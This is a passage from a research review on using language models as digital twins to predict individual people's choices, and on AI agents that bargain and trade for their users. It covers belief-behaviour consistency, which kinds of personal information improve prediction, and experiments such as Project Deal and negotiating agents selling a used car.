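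The other explanation is that the models are missing something predictable. People repeat their choices more often than chance, and about 61 percent of the variation around the item means in Twin-2K-500 was stable. Models also seem to fail to use some of the information they are given, since the regression by Ahn and colleagues extracted more from the same survey records, though it also used other people's answers.

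*Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* provides a little more evidence of this. For 100 participants in Twin-2K-500, a model rewrote each survey record as a profile of the person's background, way of making decisions, and values. Using the profile instead of the full record raised accuracy by 1.27 percentage points with one small model and 1.19 with another, even though the profile was based on the same answers. Most of the improvement came from predicting hypothetical purchases.

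People's behaviour can be stable and still depend on something the surveys never asked about. A man might give away exactly $1 every time because his father taught him to. If no questionnaire asked about that, a model that had only his survey answers would have no basis for predicting his choice. Both explanations could therefore be partly right.

To test whether the surveys lacked information about people's choices or the simulation missed it, researchers could train a regression on some participants' survey answers and paid choices. The regression and the simulation would then each predict other participants' paid choices from their survey answers alone. If the regression achieved a substantial share of the possible improvement in prediction and the simulation did not, the surveys must have contained information that the simulation missed. If the regression also achieved almost no improvement,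 even with thousands of participants, while people's earlier choices predicted their later ones well, the surveys probably lacked the information.

The baseline for this comparison should again be the median choice. A regression trained on a few hundred people may predict poorly because it has too little data. If its predictions were still improving as researchers added more people, it would be too early to conclude that survey answers are poor predictors of choices.

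Existing regressions come close to this test, but Ahn's and Peng's teams mostly predicted ratings and other stated answers, not choices with real money at stake. Frey and colleagues' findings suggest that general questionnaires would do little to help a regression predict choices in risk tasks. Falk and colleagues' results suggest that the regression would predict better if the survey also asked people what they would do in a hypothetical version of the same task.

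## Whether a simulated person's stated beliefs guide its choices

To test whether a model lacks information or fails to use it, researchers can ask it to predict what a person will do and then have it act as that person. Suppose a model predicts that trusting people send more money in a trust game, but sends no more when it plays a trusting person. The model produced a relevant prediction, but its choice did not reflect it. Researchers call agreement between a model's predictions and its choices belief-behaviour consistency, where a "belief" is just the answer the model gives when asked. Most of these tests cost less to run because they need no human participants, but without human data they cannot show whether a simulation resembles a particular person.

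### Personas in the trust game

*Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) tested three open models released in 2024: Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models played 50 synthetic personas, each with demographic details and randomly assigned levels of the Big Five traits. Each persona had $10 and moved first in a trust game, so the amount it sent could depend only on the persona and the rules.

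Before the game, the researchers asked each model how a trait affects behaviour, for example whether older people are more trusting than younger ones, and the model ranked the levels of the trait. The researchers then ranked the same levels by the average amount the personas sent, and correlated the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are the same, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The table gives the median correlation across nine traits for three versions of the question.

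| What the model had to do | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by trust, without hearing about the game | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Rank by trust, after reading the rules | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Estimate the dollars sent, after reading the rules | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The personas mostly behaved in the direction the models had stated, but not reliably, and explaining the game beforehand did not help. Results varied greatly by trait. All three models were perfectly consistent on openness, whichever question they answered, while every score on education was negative. Scores for traits with only two levels, such as being a US citizen or not, mean little because they can only be 1 or −1, so a random guess would get a perfect score half the time.

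A model can also get the order right and the size of the effect wrong. To measure size, Mannekote and colleagues used the share of the variation in amounts sent that a trait accounts for:

η² = variation between the averages for each level of the trait ÷ total variation

When the models estimated dollar amounts, they generally overstated these effects. All three overstated the effect of openness, with stated and enacted shares differing by 54 to 56 percentage points, even though they got the order exactly right.

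The researchers also put each model's own stated rankings into the prompt before it played. Consistency rose from 0.50 to 0.80 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.40 to 1.00 for the 8B version, but fell from 0.40 to almost zero for Gemma. The researchers then supplied altered rankings to see whether they could impose a different belief. Even when these rankings had a correlation of 0.8 with the model's own, the consistency between the personas' behaviour and the imposed ranking was only 0.30 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.08 for Gemma and −0.14 for Llama 3.1 8B. The 70B model could plausibly have scored about 0.4 while ignoring the new ranking entirely, so there is little sign that the instruction worked.

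In the last test, a model forecast its own moves as one persona for up to six rounds, against a partner who returned a fixed $1, $3 or $5 whenever enough money was available. The forecasts generally got worse for later rounds, except that Llama 3.1 8B's error stayed flat or fell slightly against the partners who returned $3 or $5.

These results suggest that models sometimes fail to use what they can state. The personas were not based on real people, so the results do not show how much this failure contributes to errors in simulating real people. A more direct test would give a model real participants' survey records, ask it to predict each person's choice, and separately ask it to choose as that person. If the predictions matched the real choices more closely than the role-played choices did, the model would be failing to use information in role-play that it could use in prediction.

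### Why the questions and the choices need separate sessions

A language model's reply depends on everything earlier in the conversation. If a model describes itself as cautious and then makes a cautious choice, the choice could reflect a lasting tendency or simply follow from that description. Asking people about their beliefs can also change what they do next, as Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, but with a model, researchers can avoid this problem by asking for the choice in a new conversation.

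In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models questionnaires about specific behaviours, followed by tasks that measured those behaviours. One task measured sycophancy by checking whether a model changed its answer to a moral dilemma after a user disagreed. The correlation between the models' stated intentions and their behaviour was 0.47 when the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, but −0.07 when they were in separate conversations. The models' questionnaire answers stayed fairly similar while their behaviour changed, which suggests that the questionnaire influenced what they did.

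The researchers then tested whether giving the models personas would restore the link. They compared runs using 30 fictional character descriptions with runs that varied only the sampling settings and general instructions. With personas, the models' self-reports became more varied in half of the combinations of model and task, and more consistent between sessions in three-quarters.

Personas did not consistently strengthen the link between models' self-reports and their behaviour. When the two were measured in separate sessions, the correlation for sycophancy rose only from −0.07 to 0.09. For honesty, which the researchers measured by how well a model's confidence matched its accuracy, the correlation fell from 0.53 to 0.38. The other two tasks, on risk-taking and implicit bias, showed no clear change. Nine of the 11 models had shown no positive link in separate sessions without personas,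 and adding personas did not restore it in any of them. The other two, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, still had a positive link with personas, but it was weaker.

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the same group, found a similar gap between self-reports and behaviour. Telling models to be agreeable greatly raised their self-reported agreeableness (a regression coefficient of 3.95) but had almost no effect on sycophancy (0.03). This result is weaker evidence of a fault, because broad personality traits predict specific behaviours poorly in people too. Both studies also used personas much less detailed than a real participant's record, so a detailed record might affect behaviour more.

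Separate sessions are also closer to how people would use a delegate. A developer might question it in one conversation and have it bargain in another, where the prompt no longer includes its earlier statements. The developer could copy them into the new prompt, much as Mannekote and colleagues did, but their results suggest that this helps some models and harms others.

### When personas talk to each other

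Some inconsistencies appear only over a longer exchange. In *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025) surveyed personas individually about topics such as taxes and soft drinks, then paired them for conversations. Another model rated each pair's agreement from 1 to 5. The researchers tested nine open models and examined Gemma 3 12B most closely.

As expected, average agreement fell from 3.76 between personas with the same preference to 1.90 between those furthest apart. But agreement reached only 2.6 between personas who both strongly disliked something, compared with 4.8 between those who both strongly liked it, although both kinds of pairs had equal reason to agree. Instructing both personas to take a firm stance also raised agreement between opponents by 0.20 points, when it should have lowered it.

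The researchers based their expectations on theories of human discussion and did not run the same conversations with people, so real pairs might not meet all of those expectations either. A drift towards agreement would still matter for a delegate that has to hold out for a better price. *Stable Personas* (2026) reports a related problem. As the conversation went on, models kept describing themselves in line with their persona, but raters saw less and less of that persona.

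### Stronger models and fine-tuning

Newer models may be more consistent. Yamin, Tang and colleagues tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on medical cases, without personas. They asked each model for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, for a diagnosis. If the stated probability captured everything the model used, adding the diagnosis would not improve predictions of whether the patient had the condition. Adding it reduced the prediction error by an average of 15 percent for Llama 4 Scout, but only about 5 or 6 percent for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, so the stated probabilities of those two models left out less of what guided their decisions.

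Small models still contradict themselves often, even on simple problems. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, tested six models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families. In one problem, offering a student unnecessary support costs 100, while failing to help a student who then drops out costs 1,000. The cheaper choice on average depends on a threshold:

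offer support if the probability of dropping out ≥ 100 ÷ (100 + 1,000), or about 9 percent

If a model puts the probability that a student will leave at 30 percent and then withholds support, its decision contradicts its estimate. When the models answered without reasoning step by step, between a quarter and a half of their decisions were inconsistent in this way. Their estimates also shifted when the researchers mentioned the costs, though the costs are not evidence of how likely the student is to leave.

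Fine-tuning reduced both problems. Each training example paired a probability the model had given earlier with the action that followed from it. The improvement carried over to new subjects, but less well to unfamiliar ways of presenting the costs, where models trained to answer directly still contradicted themselves 16 to 43 percent of the time. Because the training never used the real outcomes, a model that wrongly gave a student a 5 percent chance of dropping out would learn to act on that estimate and withhold support the student may need.

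Fine-tuning on human responses has a different aim, since people contradict themselves too. *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2025) used a game in which 929 American adults played robbers choosing between two beaches. A queen announced where she had placed new security, but she might have been lying. Participants estimated how likely each beach was to have the new security, then chose to rob one or neither, with a possible bonus depending on the result. Among participants who rated one beach more likely to be secured and could have avoided it, robbing that beach counted as a contradiction.

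People contradicted themselves in this way 24.7 percent of the time. GPT-4.1 did so almost every time when given only each participant's demographics. Fine-tuning it on about 30 people from one of the eight experimental groups cut the rate by more than half. Fine-tuning it on a quarter of the participants from all eight groups brought the rate to 23.8 or 24.4 percent, depending on how the researchers chose the sample.

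The fine-tuned models still did not reproduce all the relationships in the human data. The original analysis found 13 statistically significant effects, such as a relationship between beliefs and the choice of beach. The best model reproduced ten of them and added three that were not in the human data. It had learned roughly how often people contradict themselves, which a model can do without being able to predict who does so or when.

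### Consistent with itself or faithful to a person

A simulation can also be too consistent, and it would score higher for this error on a test of belief-behaviour consistency. In *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026) gave models the profiles of real survey participants and asked the models about believing and sharing misinformation. The simulated people's willingness to share a claim followed their belief in it more closely than real people's did.

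The robbery game shows why consistency and fidelity are different. In a simplified version, 400 people and their simulations all believe that the first beach is the guarded one, and each must rob one of the two. Three hundred people act on that belief and rob the second beach, while 100 rob the first. A simulation reproduces this rate exactly, but its contradictions have nothing to do with which people contradict themselves. On average, the results would be:

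| | Simulation acts on its belief | Simulation acts against its belief |
|---|---|---|
| Person acts on their belief | 225 matches | 75 misses |
| Person acts against their belief | 75 misses | 25 matches |

The simulation contradicts itself exactly as often as people do, but it correctly predicts only 250 of the 400 choices (62.5 percent). A simulation that always acted on its stated belief would correctly predict 300 (75 percent), but it would miss everyone who robbed the guarded beach. To get all 400 right, a simulation would have to contradict itself for the same 100 people who contradicted themselves.

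The simulation that always acts on its belief is no better than a constant baseline, yet a check of whether choices match stated beliefs would score it above the other two. The same check would score the perfect simulation no higher than the one whose contradictions were random.

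## Which information about a person improves prediction of their choices

A simulation's choices may be consistent with its stated beliefs and still predict a person's choices badly because the prompt contains nothing relevant to those choices. Researchers have given models many kinds of information about a person, from a few background facts to a month of phone screenshots. The clearest way to judge whether one kind helps is to predict the same people's choices with and without it. Few studies do this for choices with real money at stake, so most of the evidence comes from survey answers, hypothetical purchases or the average behaviour of a group.

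### Demographics and self-written descriptions

Demographic facts can help predict a choice only if demographic groups choose differently. In the mega-study by Peng and colleagues, adding these facts improved correlations but hardly changed accuracy. In Psych-201, a few background facts barely improved predictions of what people did in experiments.

People's own writing may include details that no questionnaire asks about, such as a father's advice always to give a stranger a dollar. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tests whether models can use such writing to predict a person's answers to a personality questionnaire. Many of the predictions stayed close to the population average or to what the model would have predicted for anyone. GPT-4 avoided this most convincingly, but only to a limited extent.

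Giving models each person's actual Big Five scores did not change the overall conclusion. Because the researchers scored only questionnaire answers, we don't know whether self-written text helps predict choices.

### Survey histories

A long survey record can show what someone values, how they spend money and how they see themselves. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann built digital twins from the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has surveyed households since 1984 and was not designed for simulating people. They gave three open-weight models up to 766 answers from each of 500 participants and had the models predict 183 other answers. The table shows the results for one model, Qwen 3, run without step-by-step reasoning.

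| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% to 66% | 0 |
| 38 demographic facts | 70.6% | 0.265 |
| Demographics and 182 other answers | 70.6% | 0.248 |
| Demographics and 364 other answers | 73.2% | 0.351 |
| Demographics and 546 other answers | 75.4% | 0.434 |
| Demographics and 728 other answers | 76.2% | 0.504 |

The first 182 answers did not improve this model's predictions, although Kinzinger and Hartmann had chosen the questions on which people's answers varied most. Choosing questions at random worked about as well. Kinzinger and Hartmann did not test choosing questions by their relevance to the one being predicted.

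The highest correlation in the table is well above the mega-study's 0.197. Kinzinger and Hartmann think this is because the panel's questions reveal more about individuals. Another possible reason is that they picked the test questions at random from the same pool as the questions in the prompt. They removed near-duplicates, but over half of the test questions concerned migration, housing or work, and the prompts contained many other answers on the same subjects. The mega-study's questions had much less to do with its participants' records.

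The improvement in accuracy may also look larger than it is. With nothing about the person in the prompt, Qwen gave everyone the same answer, which was the model's guess rather than the most common human answer. Predicting the most common human answer for everyone would probably have been a more accurate baseline.

Two of the three models were 6 to 7 percentage points more accurate when given a person's original questions and answers instead of a written summary. A summary can lose detail. For example, one participant chose the lowest of six points for whether she gets annoyed when others take her attention away, but the summary said only that she does not get annoyed. Correlations barely changed, however, so the original answers did little more than the summary to help the models tell people apart.

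*Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, by contrast, reports that a profile of people's background, decision-making and values gave slightly more accurate predictions than their original answers. The part on values covered a person's budget, attitudes to risk and concern for others.

Adding the part of the profile on values to the other two parts raised accuracy on hypothetical purchases by 3.4 percentage points with one small model and 2.6 with another. Adding the part on decision-making to the other two brought no significant improvement. Letting the model that wrote the profiles draw bolder conclusions from the answers did not help either.

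Predictions of purchases were less accurate with a plain description of the same length than with the three-part profile, by 2.2 and 1.4 points, so the benefit did not come only from shortening the record. But the part of the profile on values made predictions worse on two questions about money already spent, by 7 and 11 points. Purchases made up a third of the scored answers. With all 17 tasks weighted equally, the profile significantly outperformed the original answers with only one of the two models.

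### Choosing the relevant answers

A few relevant answers may be more useful than a person's whole record, as Deng, Ye and Candogan found in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026). They used the hypothetical purchase questions in Twin-2K-500, such as whether a participant would buy a box of Capri Sun drinks for $9.43. A language model suggested six characteristics that might affect these decisions and found each person's relevant survey answers. The researchers then kept a characteristic only if it improved predictions for 20 people and 20 products.

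Two characteristics remained: restraint in spending and a preference for distinctive brands. Only seven survey questions measured them, including one about whether the person has trouble limiting their spending. A written rule specified when the simulation should consider each characteristic. For example, it should consider a person's preference for distinctive brands only if the product was clearly mainstream or clearly unusual.

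The researchers then tested the method on 30 other people and 20 other products. Participants had answered the purchase questions twice, so the table compares the predictions with both sets of answers.

| Information given to GPT-5.4 nano | Accuracy on first answers | Accuracy on repeated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full survey record | 57.3% | 55.8% |
| Seven answers and the written rule | 62.3% | 62.6% |

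People gave the same answer both times in 85 percent of cases. Always predicting the more common answer would be right at least half the time. The simulation given seven answers therefore closed at most 36 percent of the gap between that baseline and 85 percent, and the simulation given the full record closed at most 21 percent. Three other models, including the larger GPT-5.4, were also given the full record, and none significantly outperformed the small model given seven answers.

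The method had also learned from 20 other people's purchases, which the simulations with the full record were not given. The written rule may therefore have helped partly by correcting how often the simulations bought things overall. Deng and colleagues could check this by keeping the rule but giving each simulation someone else's seven answers. If accuracy stayed the same, the improvement would not come from information about the individual.

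### Interviews

An interview can reveal circumstances and reasons that a fixed set of questions misses. In the earlier version of the Stanford study, interviews accounted for most of the improvement over demographics on the General Social Survey. Simulations based on interviews alone reached 83 percent of retest accuracy, according to *Synthetic Personalities*, and adding survey answers raised this only to 86 percent.

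The improvement did not extend to choices. In the paid games of the newer Stanford study, the simulations did no better than predicting the same choice for everyone. A two-hour life story may contain little about how someone would divide $5 with a stranger. Asking about times when the person bargained, lent money or felt cheated might be more informative.

### Measured preferences

Researchers can also measure a preference directly and put the result in the prompt. Social value orientation, for example, is how much weight people give to others' earnings compared with their own. In the usual test, people choose between ways of dividing points with another person in six questions, and the researcher calculates an angle:

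orientation = arctan[(average points to the other − 50) ÷ (average points to oneself − 50)]

On the scale for social value orientation, someone who averages 85 points for herself and 85 for the other person has an angle of 45 degrees, which counts as cooperative, while someone who averages 85 for herself and 50 for the other person has an angle of 0, which counts as individualistic. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) cites earlier research that found this trait had the strongest link to choices in social dilemmas of any trait studied.

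In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) tested this conditioning in the centipede game. Two players take turns choosing whether to end the game or pass. The pot starts at 40 points and grows by 40 with each pass. Whoever ends the game gets three-quarters of the pot, and the other player gets the rest. The first player can take 30 points immediately. If she passes and the other player then ends the game, she gets only 20, but if both pass, she can take 90 on her next turn.

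If nobody ends the game within six turns, both players get nothing in one version and split the final pot equally in the other. The researchers gave eight models the orientations of real participants and compared how often the models and people ended the game at each turn. The table shows the average error on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Ending if nobody stops | Error without orientations | Error with orientations | Models worse than random choices, with orientations |
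|---|---|---|---|
| Both get nothing | 0.32 | 0.24 | 6 of 8 |
| Equal split | 0.46 | 0.28 | 3 of 8 |

When models were not given orientations, most made nearly the same choice every time, while people's choices varied. So a player who ended the game with a probability of one half at every turn could come closer to the human average than a sophisticated model. Models given more cooperative orientations generally passed more often, as more cooperative people do. This may partly reflect instruction-following, because the prompt required the model to act on the stated preferences.

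Saponara and colleagues combined the simulated choices in proportion to how common each orientation was and did not match them to individuals. A model could therefore score well without predicting who would pass. The participants had taken the orientation test and played the game, so the researchers could test individual predictions with their existing data.

Telling a model how generous to be may also fail to override its own tendencies. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* describes simulated players with assigned orientations playing Port of Mars, a game in which players balance personal gain against maintaining a shared settlement. The settlement survived in 81 percent of games, significantly more often than in recent studies with people. The models may be cooperative by default, but their consistent communication may also have contributed, since communicating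 consistently helps human groups survive too.

### Twenty-one indicators and the ultimatum game

In most comparisons, a fuller set of measured preferences improved simulations of ultimatum-game responders more than simulations of proposers. *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics* (Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino, 2025) created 1,000 simulated players using records from a paid study of Americans. Each player's prompt contained one participant's scores on 21 indicators, such as altruism, trust, patience, risk aversion and dislike of having less than others, along with a few demographic facts and a reasoning test score.

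The researchers compared the results with human data using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to be shifted to turn it into the other. The table shows how much the distance fell compared with players that had no such information. The six indicators were chosen from the 21.

| Model | Responders, 21 indicators | Responders, 6 indicators | Proposers, 21 indicators | Proposers, 6 indicators |
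|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69% | 53% | 18% | 15% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58% | 36% | 13% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24% | 64% | 23% | 33% |

Without the indicators, the simulated responders accepted almost any offer above 20 of the 100 coins, whereas people often rejected low offers. A responder only has to react to an offer, and several of the indicators measure how people feel about unequal outcomes. A proposer must also predict what the other player will accept, which may explain why the indicators helped less with proposers. Gemini did better with fewer indicators, perhaps because it applied each one too literally.

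Kitadai and colleagues took the indicators and the ultimatum-game data from different groups of people, so they could not compare each simulated person's offer with one the real person had made. Shuffling the profiles among the simulated proposers would not change the distribution of offers, and so would not change the score. The results show that measured preferences can make a simulated population more realistic, but not whether they help a model predict what one person will offer.

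### Earlier choices in the same game

A person's earlier choice is the most obvious evidence of what they will do next. If the woman from Ohio gave $1 in a dictator game last month, a model can predict that she will give $1 again. Researchers calculate the retest benchmark the same way, so a model that copies her earlier choice would gain 100 percent of the headroom by definition, without using any other information about her.

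Similar problems arise when the earlier and later questions differ but the answer to one largely reveals the answer to the other, as with the two questions about attending an event in the pricing study by Choi and colleagues.

This supports collecting such data for a delegate that will repeat a familiar task, though a simple rule that copies the person's last choice might do just as well. It does not show that the delegate would choose correctly in an unfamiliar situation.

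### Testing transfer to a new game

The usual digital-twin records include choices in economic games, but the Columbia studies used these records mainly to predict stated answers and hypothetical decisions. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) includes a more direct test of transfer, in which models see what a player did in other economic games and predict the player's first move in a new one.

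The benchmark uses game records from thousands of people and scores both individual predictions and the overall distribution. Across its tasks, general-purpose models tended to underestimate how much people differ, while models trained on behavioural data often did worse at predicting individuals. The task without any earlier choices has only a distribution score, so the benchmark's standard scores do not measure how much a player's other games improve predictions of their individual choices.

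To measure how much an earlier choice helps predict a later one, researchers could have people play a dictator game and then, some weeks later, take the second mover's role in a trust game. The model would see only the first choice and predict what share of the money each person returns. Some participants would play the trust game again later as a retest. For comparison, the researchers would also need to run the model with no earlier choice and with another participant's choice.

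Suppose the results were as follows:

| Prediction of the share returned | Average error |
|---|---|
| Median choice for everyone | 0.25 |
| Model with another person's dictator-game choice | 0.24 |
| Model with the person's own dictator-game choice | 0.20 |
| The person's own earlier choice in the trust game | 0.17 |

When the model is given a choice made by the person it is predicting, it gains 0.05 of a possible 0.08, or about 63 percent. With someone else's choice, it still gains 0.01, which must come from general knowledge of how people play. The person's own choice therefore accounts for the other 0.04, half of the possible gain.

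The model should also have to beat a simple rule, such as predicting that someone who gave away 20 percent in the first game will return 20 percent in the second. A regression trained on other people's choices in both games would show how strongly those choices are related. The relationship could be weak, as it was between Frey and colleagues' risk tasks. It may be stronger between games about sharing, as the link between social value orientation and the centipede game suggests.

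Unusual stakes would make it harder for a model to rely on published results. Testing several pairs of games would also help, because success with one pair could just mean the two games were nearly the same.

### Records of everyday behaviour

Phones and computers record what people do without requiring them to describe themselves. In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) used four weeks of screenshots from the phones of 20 adults. A model turned 1.9 million screenshots into about 360,000 short descriptions of actions, such as opening an app or sending a message.

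The researchers trained a separate copy of their predictor, LongNAP, on each person's first two weeks of data and tested it on the fourth week. Each copy read the person's last 16 actions and predicted the next eight. To do this, it wrote a note about what the person seemed to be doing, searched its earlier notes about that person for similar situations, and revised its prediction. Another model rated how similar the predicted and actual actions were, from 0 to 1.

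LongNAP averaged 0.38, compared with 0.27 for the best prompted model, which could also search the person's history. About 17 percent of LongNAP's predictions scored at least 0.5, which roughly means the main activity was right but some details were wrong. Among its most confident predictions, the share was 26 percent. A version trained on ten people and tested on five others beat the best prompted model by 13 percent, compared with 39 percent for versions trained on the individual being predicted, so training on the individual seems to have helped.

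The model that scored the predictions had also provided the feedback for LongNAP's training, which may have inflated LongNAP's score. But when two of the researchers compared predictions themselves, they preferred LongNAP's 79 percent of the time. Shaikh and colleagues did not compare LongNAP with a simple rule based on each person's most frequent actions, so LongNAP may mainly have learned habits, such as which app someone opens after checking messages.

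Such habits could help an assistant anticipate what its user wants to do next. They may be less useful for predicting how much the user would pay for a car or accept in a negotiation. Payment records and past messages about prices would be more relevant, but collecting them would expose a lot about both the user and the people they deal with. Tang and colleagues' shopping tests also suggest that personalisation has limits, since the personalised simulator had almost the same hit rate as the general one.

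### Evidence by type of information

In the table, "No test" means that none of the studies discussed above measured the effect.

| Information | Cost to collect | Effect on survey fidelity | Effect on behavioural fidelity | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | A few questions | Small gain in accuracy over an empty prompt | Almost none in Psych-201, where models also saw earlier responses | Good for surveys, limited for first choices |
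| Self-written text | A short piece of writing | Gains for only some models and traits | No test | Weak |
| Survey history | Hours of questions, or little if a panel already exists | Accuracy gain over demographics of 0.2 points in the mega-study and about 5 in the German panel | Small gains on hypothetical purchases | Moderate for surveys, weak for choices |
| Interview | About two hours per person | Clear gain on the General Social Survey | No gain over a constant in paid games | Moderate, mostly from one project |
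| Measured preferences | Six questions for social value orientation, a longer study for 21 indicators | No test | Group behaviour more realistic; individuals: No test | Weak for individuals |
| Earlier choices in the same game | One earlier session | No test | Close to the retest by design | Good for repeated choices, none for new ones |
| Earlier choices in other games | One session with several games | No test of their separate effect | Individual gain over no earlier choices: No test | Very weak |
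| Passive records | Weeks of recording and a serious loss of privacy | No test | Better predictions of phone use; choices about money: No test | Weak, from 20 people |

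## AI delegates that bargain and trade for a person

An AI delegate can be useful without making the choices its principal would have made. If a man would have sold his desk for $40 and his delegate sells it for $60, he is unlikely to object, even though the delegate did not do what he would have done. Researchers can therefore judge delegates by how much money they earn, how satisfied their principals are, whether they obey instructions, or whether they choose as their principals would have. Only the last of these criteria measures behavioural fidelity.

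### A market run by Claude

The most realistic of these experiments is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), in which people traded real belongings. In December 2025 the company recruited 69 of its employees in San Francisco and gave each a $100 budget. Claude, the company's language model, interviewed them for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should negotiate. The employees' answers became their agents' instructions. For a week the agents posted listings and haggled on Slack, and they could not consult the people they represented.

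The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. In a survey afterwards, 46 percent of participants said they would pay for such a service. They gave individual deals an average fairness rating of about 4 on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Some deals could still have been unfair, since ratings of 2 and 6 also average 4.

Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, with the same people and the same instructions. In two runs, Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most advanced model at the time, represented everyone. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. The 186 deals come from one of the all-Opus runs, the only run of the four in which participants actually exchanged the goods.

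| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more |
| Price of the same item when selling | $2.68 higher |
| Price of the same item when buying | $2.45 lower |
| Satisfaction with deals, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher, not statistically significant |
| Average fairness rating | 4.05 for Opus, 4.06 for Haiku |

The price differences are about a fifth of the median item price of $12. In one case, the same buyer paid the same seller $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Anthropic notes that the price estimates could be too high if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities.

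The participants showed no clear sign of noticing. Twenty-eight of them had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results of all four runs, without knowing which model had produced them, 17 ranked their Opus run higher and 11 their Haiku run. This split could easily occur by chance, but with only 28 people the comparison could also miss a modest preference. People may also have cared more about what they got than about saving $2.

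An agent can correctly predict what someone likes and still not act as they would. One agent bought the man it represented a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Anthropic found it uncanny that the agent had worked out his taste from so little information, but said a human probably wouldn't have bought the duplicate. The agent would have passed a test that only asked which snowboard the man would like.

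Agents that followed an instruction about style did not necessarily bargain differently. One employee told his agent to talk like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it did so throughout. Others told their agents to negotiate hard, but this had no significant effect on whether their items sold or on how much they paid for things. Sellers who gave this instruction got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of the difference came from the higher asking prices they had given in their interviews.

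Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, comes closer to comparing agents with their principals. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they like to read, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. Participants also ranked ten books, and each agent's ranking agreed with its principal's on 61 percent of pairs, or about 27 of 45. A random ranking would agree on about half. A single ranking by general popularity might also beat chance, and would be the constant baseline to compare the agents with.

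The rankings are stated answers rather than trades, so they come closer to measuring how well the agents reproduce people's survey answers, but they also help explain the trades. Anthropic concludes that the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about the people they represented, and much less because of how they traded.

### Instructions for selling a used car

In Project Deal, people's instructions mattered less than the model that carried them out. *Agentic Interactions* (2026), by Imas, Lee and Misra, found nearly the opposite in an experiment with a used 2020 Toyota Camry. Each participant wrote one set of instructions for an agent that would buy the car and another for an agent that would sell it, and could run practice negotiations before submitting them. The agents then bargained with other participants' agents over several rounds.

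A seller who made no deal could trade the car in for $18,000, and a buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000. A deal therefore created $4,000 for the two sides to divide:

seller's surplus = price − $18,000

buyer's surplus = $22,000 − price

At a price of $20,500, the seller gains $2,500 and the buyer $1,500. Without a deal, neither gains anything. Participants received a bonus equal to the average surplus of their two agents divided by 1,000, so someone whose seller gained $2,500 and whose buyer gained $2,100 would earn $2.30.

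Imas and colleagues found that results depended heavily on who wrote the instructions, not only on the model's randomness. The writers' personal characteristics explained about 16.9 percent of the variation in results, and embeddings of the prompts, which represent text as lists of numbers, explained 63 percent. In what appears to be a summary of this experiment, the company Ellmo (2026) attributes about 73 percent to who wrote the buyer's and seller's instructions. That figure is secondhand, but it could plausibly be the highest of the three because a writer's identity covers everything consistent about their prompts, including whatever the embeddings miss.

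The gender and personality of the people who wrote the agents' instructions helped predict the results, even though the agents had no information about either. Some of these relationships were the reverse of those among people who bargained for themselves. If, for example, outgoing people got better prices than shy people in person, but shy people wrote more careful instructions and got better prices through their agents, a developer would be wrong to assume that outgoing people's agents bargain better. Imas and colleagues use the term "machine fluency" for the ability to write instructions that make an agent pursue one's goal effectively, and this ability differed between people in predictable ways.

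The results also varied at least as much as when people bargained for themselves. According to Ellmo, people split the surplus evenly about 35 percent of the time and agents only 14 percent. But this comparison does not match each agent with its own author, so it cannot show whether a particular agent bargained as its author would have.

Imas and colleagues gave everyone the same goal, to earn as much surplus as possible, so that differences in taste or attitude to risk should not affect the results. This isolates the effect of the instructions well, but it also removes most of what a delegate would need to know about a person. The experiment therefore measures how well people can direct an agent rather than how well it can represent them.

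The two experiments produced different findings about both models and instructions. Imas and colleagues report that better models made little difference, and Anthropic acknowledges that its findings on prompting are in tension with theirs. One possible reason is that the car sellers wrote detailed strategies, tested them and were paid for the results, whereas Anthropic mainly looked at whether people had asked for aggressive bargaining in a short interview. A large competition provides evidence that prompts matter. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), participants designed and refined prompts for negotiating agents. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports 286 of these prompt writers and 182,812 negotiations, and cites prompt strategy as a central driver of the results.

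### What people change when they stay in control

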